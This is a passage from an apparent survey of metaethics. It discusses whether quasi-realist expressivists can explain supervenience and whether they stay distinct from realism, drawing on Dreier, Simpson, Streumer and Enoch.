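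Expressivists have more to explain the more realist they sound. Dreier (2015), in *Explaining the Quasi-Real*, argues that they have lost their old advantage in explaining supervenience. Hare, Blackburn and Gibbard tried to explain why a person makes a mistake if she *judges* matching acts differently. Quasi-realists also say that wrongness is a property, and that matching acts can't differ in whether they have it. An explanation of our judgements doesn't seem to explain this. A school could require its teachers to give identical essays identical marks, but the rule wouldn't explain why identical essays are equally good. So quasi-realists, like non-naturalists, appear to have no explanation for a necessary connection between properties, although Dreier sees some reasons for optimism.

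A quasi-realist will probably reply that her talk of properties adds nothing to her talk of what is wrong. On this view, saying that matching acts can't differ in wrongness expresses the consistency that Gibbard described. Once we understand why people are committed to being consistent, there is nothing left to explain. This may be right, but the same reply is open to Parfit, whose view is a rival to expressivism. If properties in the thin sense don't need the kind of explanation that McPherson asks for, Parfit can say the same about his normative truths, which are not supposed to be parts of reality either.

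### Is there still a difference from realism?

Simpson (2017) discusses the problem of creeping minimalism, which Dreier introduced in 2004. An expressivist who accepts minimalism can say that there are normative truths, facts, properties and beliefs, which makes it hard to find a sentence that a realist accepts and the expressivist doesn't.

Dreier's solution is to compare how each side explains moral thought. Suppose we ask what it is for Mara to judge that she ought to stop. A realist's explanation will mention a property that Mara represents her stopping as having. An expressivist's will mention only her plans and attitudes, though the expressivist will add afterwards that the judgement is true. Simpson thinks this solution is nearly correct. It separates Gibbard from Enoch, but in *The real and the quasi-real* (2020), Dreier describes several ways to draw the line between the two sides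 and no longer looks for a single correct one.

Streumer doubts that much depends on where we draw this line. He considers a naturalist who thinks that to call something wrong is to say that it has the property of being something one disapproves of. Suppose Fred thinks that lying is wrong and Susan thinks it isn't. If each is describing only their own attitudes, both judgements are true, which seems terrible for a realist. Streumer's naturalist can avoid this result by saying that the relevant attitudes are those of whoever is *assessing* the judgement. When Fred assesses the two judgements, his own is true and Susan's is false, and when Susan assesses them, the reverse holds. Nobody with settled attitudes will therefore say that both are true, which is what a quasi-realist would predict.

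Streumer then imagines two communities that are alike except that quasi-realism is true of one and his version of naturalism is true of the other. People in both have the same attitudes, accept the same moral sentences and call the same judgements true. They even agree that their disapproval of lying is not what makes it wrong. If you belonged to one of these communities, you could not tell which.

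Enoch would think that both communities lack the same thing. Nothing in either community prevents Fred's judgement from being true as he assesses it while Susan's is true as she assesses it. Enoch wants there to be a fact about lying that makes one of them mistaken, no matter who assesses their judgements. A quasi-realist can repeat those words too, and take them to express a further attitude. Streumer thinks a quasi-realist could do this with everything Enoch says, but would then end up believing Enoch's view instead of her own.
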